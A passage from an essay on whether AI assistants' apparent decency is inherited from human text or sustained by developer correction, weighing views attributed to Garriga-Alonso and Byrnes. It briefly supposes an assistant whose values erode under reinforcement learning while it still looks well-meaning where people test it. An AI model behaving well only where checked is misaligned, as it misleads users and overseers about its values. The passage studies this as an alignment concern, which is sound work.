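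Garriga-Alonso's evidence is less useful for deciding whether the decency came from human text. Developers also give models examples of good conduct and keep correcting the faults they find, which could keep an assistant well-meaning even if reinforcement learning were weakening what it had inherited. Byrnes is mainly worried about future systems that get much more of their ability from reward than current ones do, and we can't tell from today's assistants what those would be like. The record is also most reassuring about conduct that people routinely test, because an assistant that had stopped considering animals, for example, would still seem well-meaning to almost everyone who used it.
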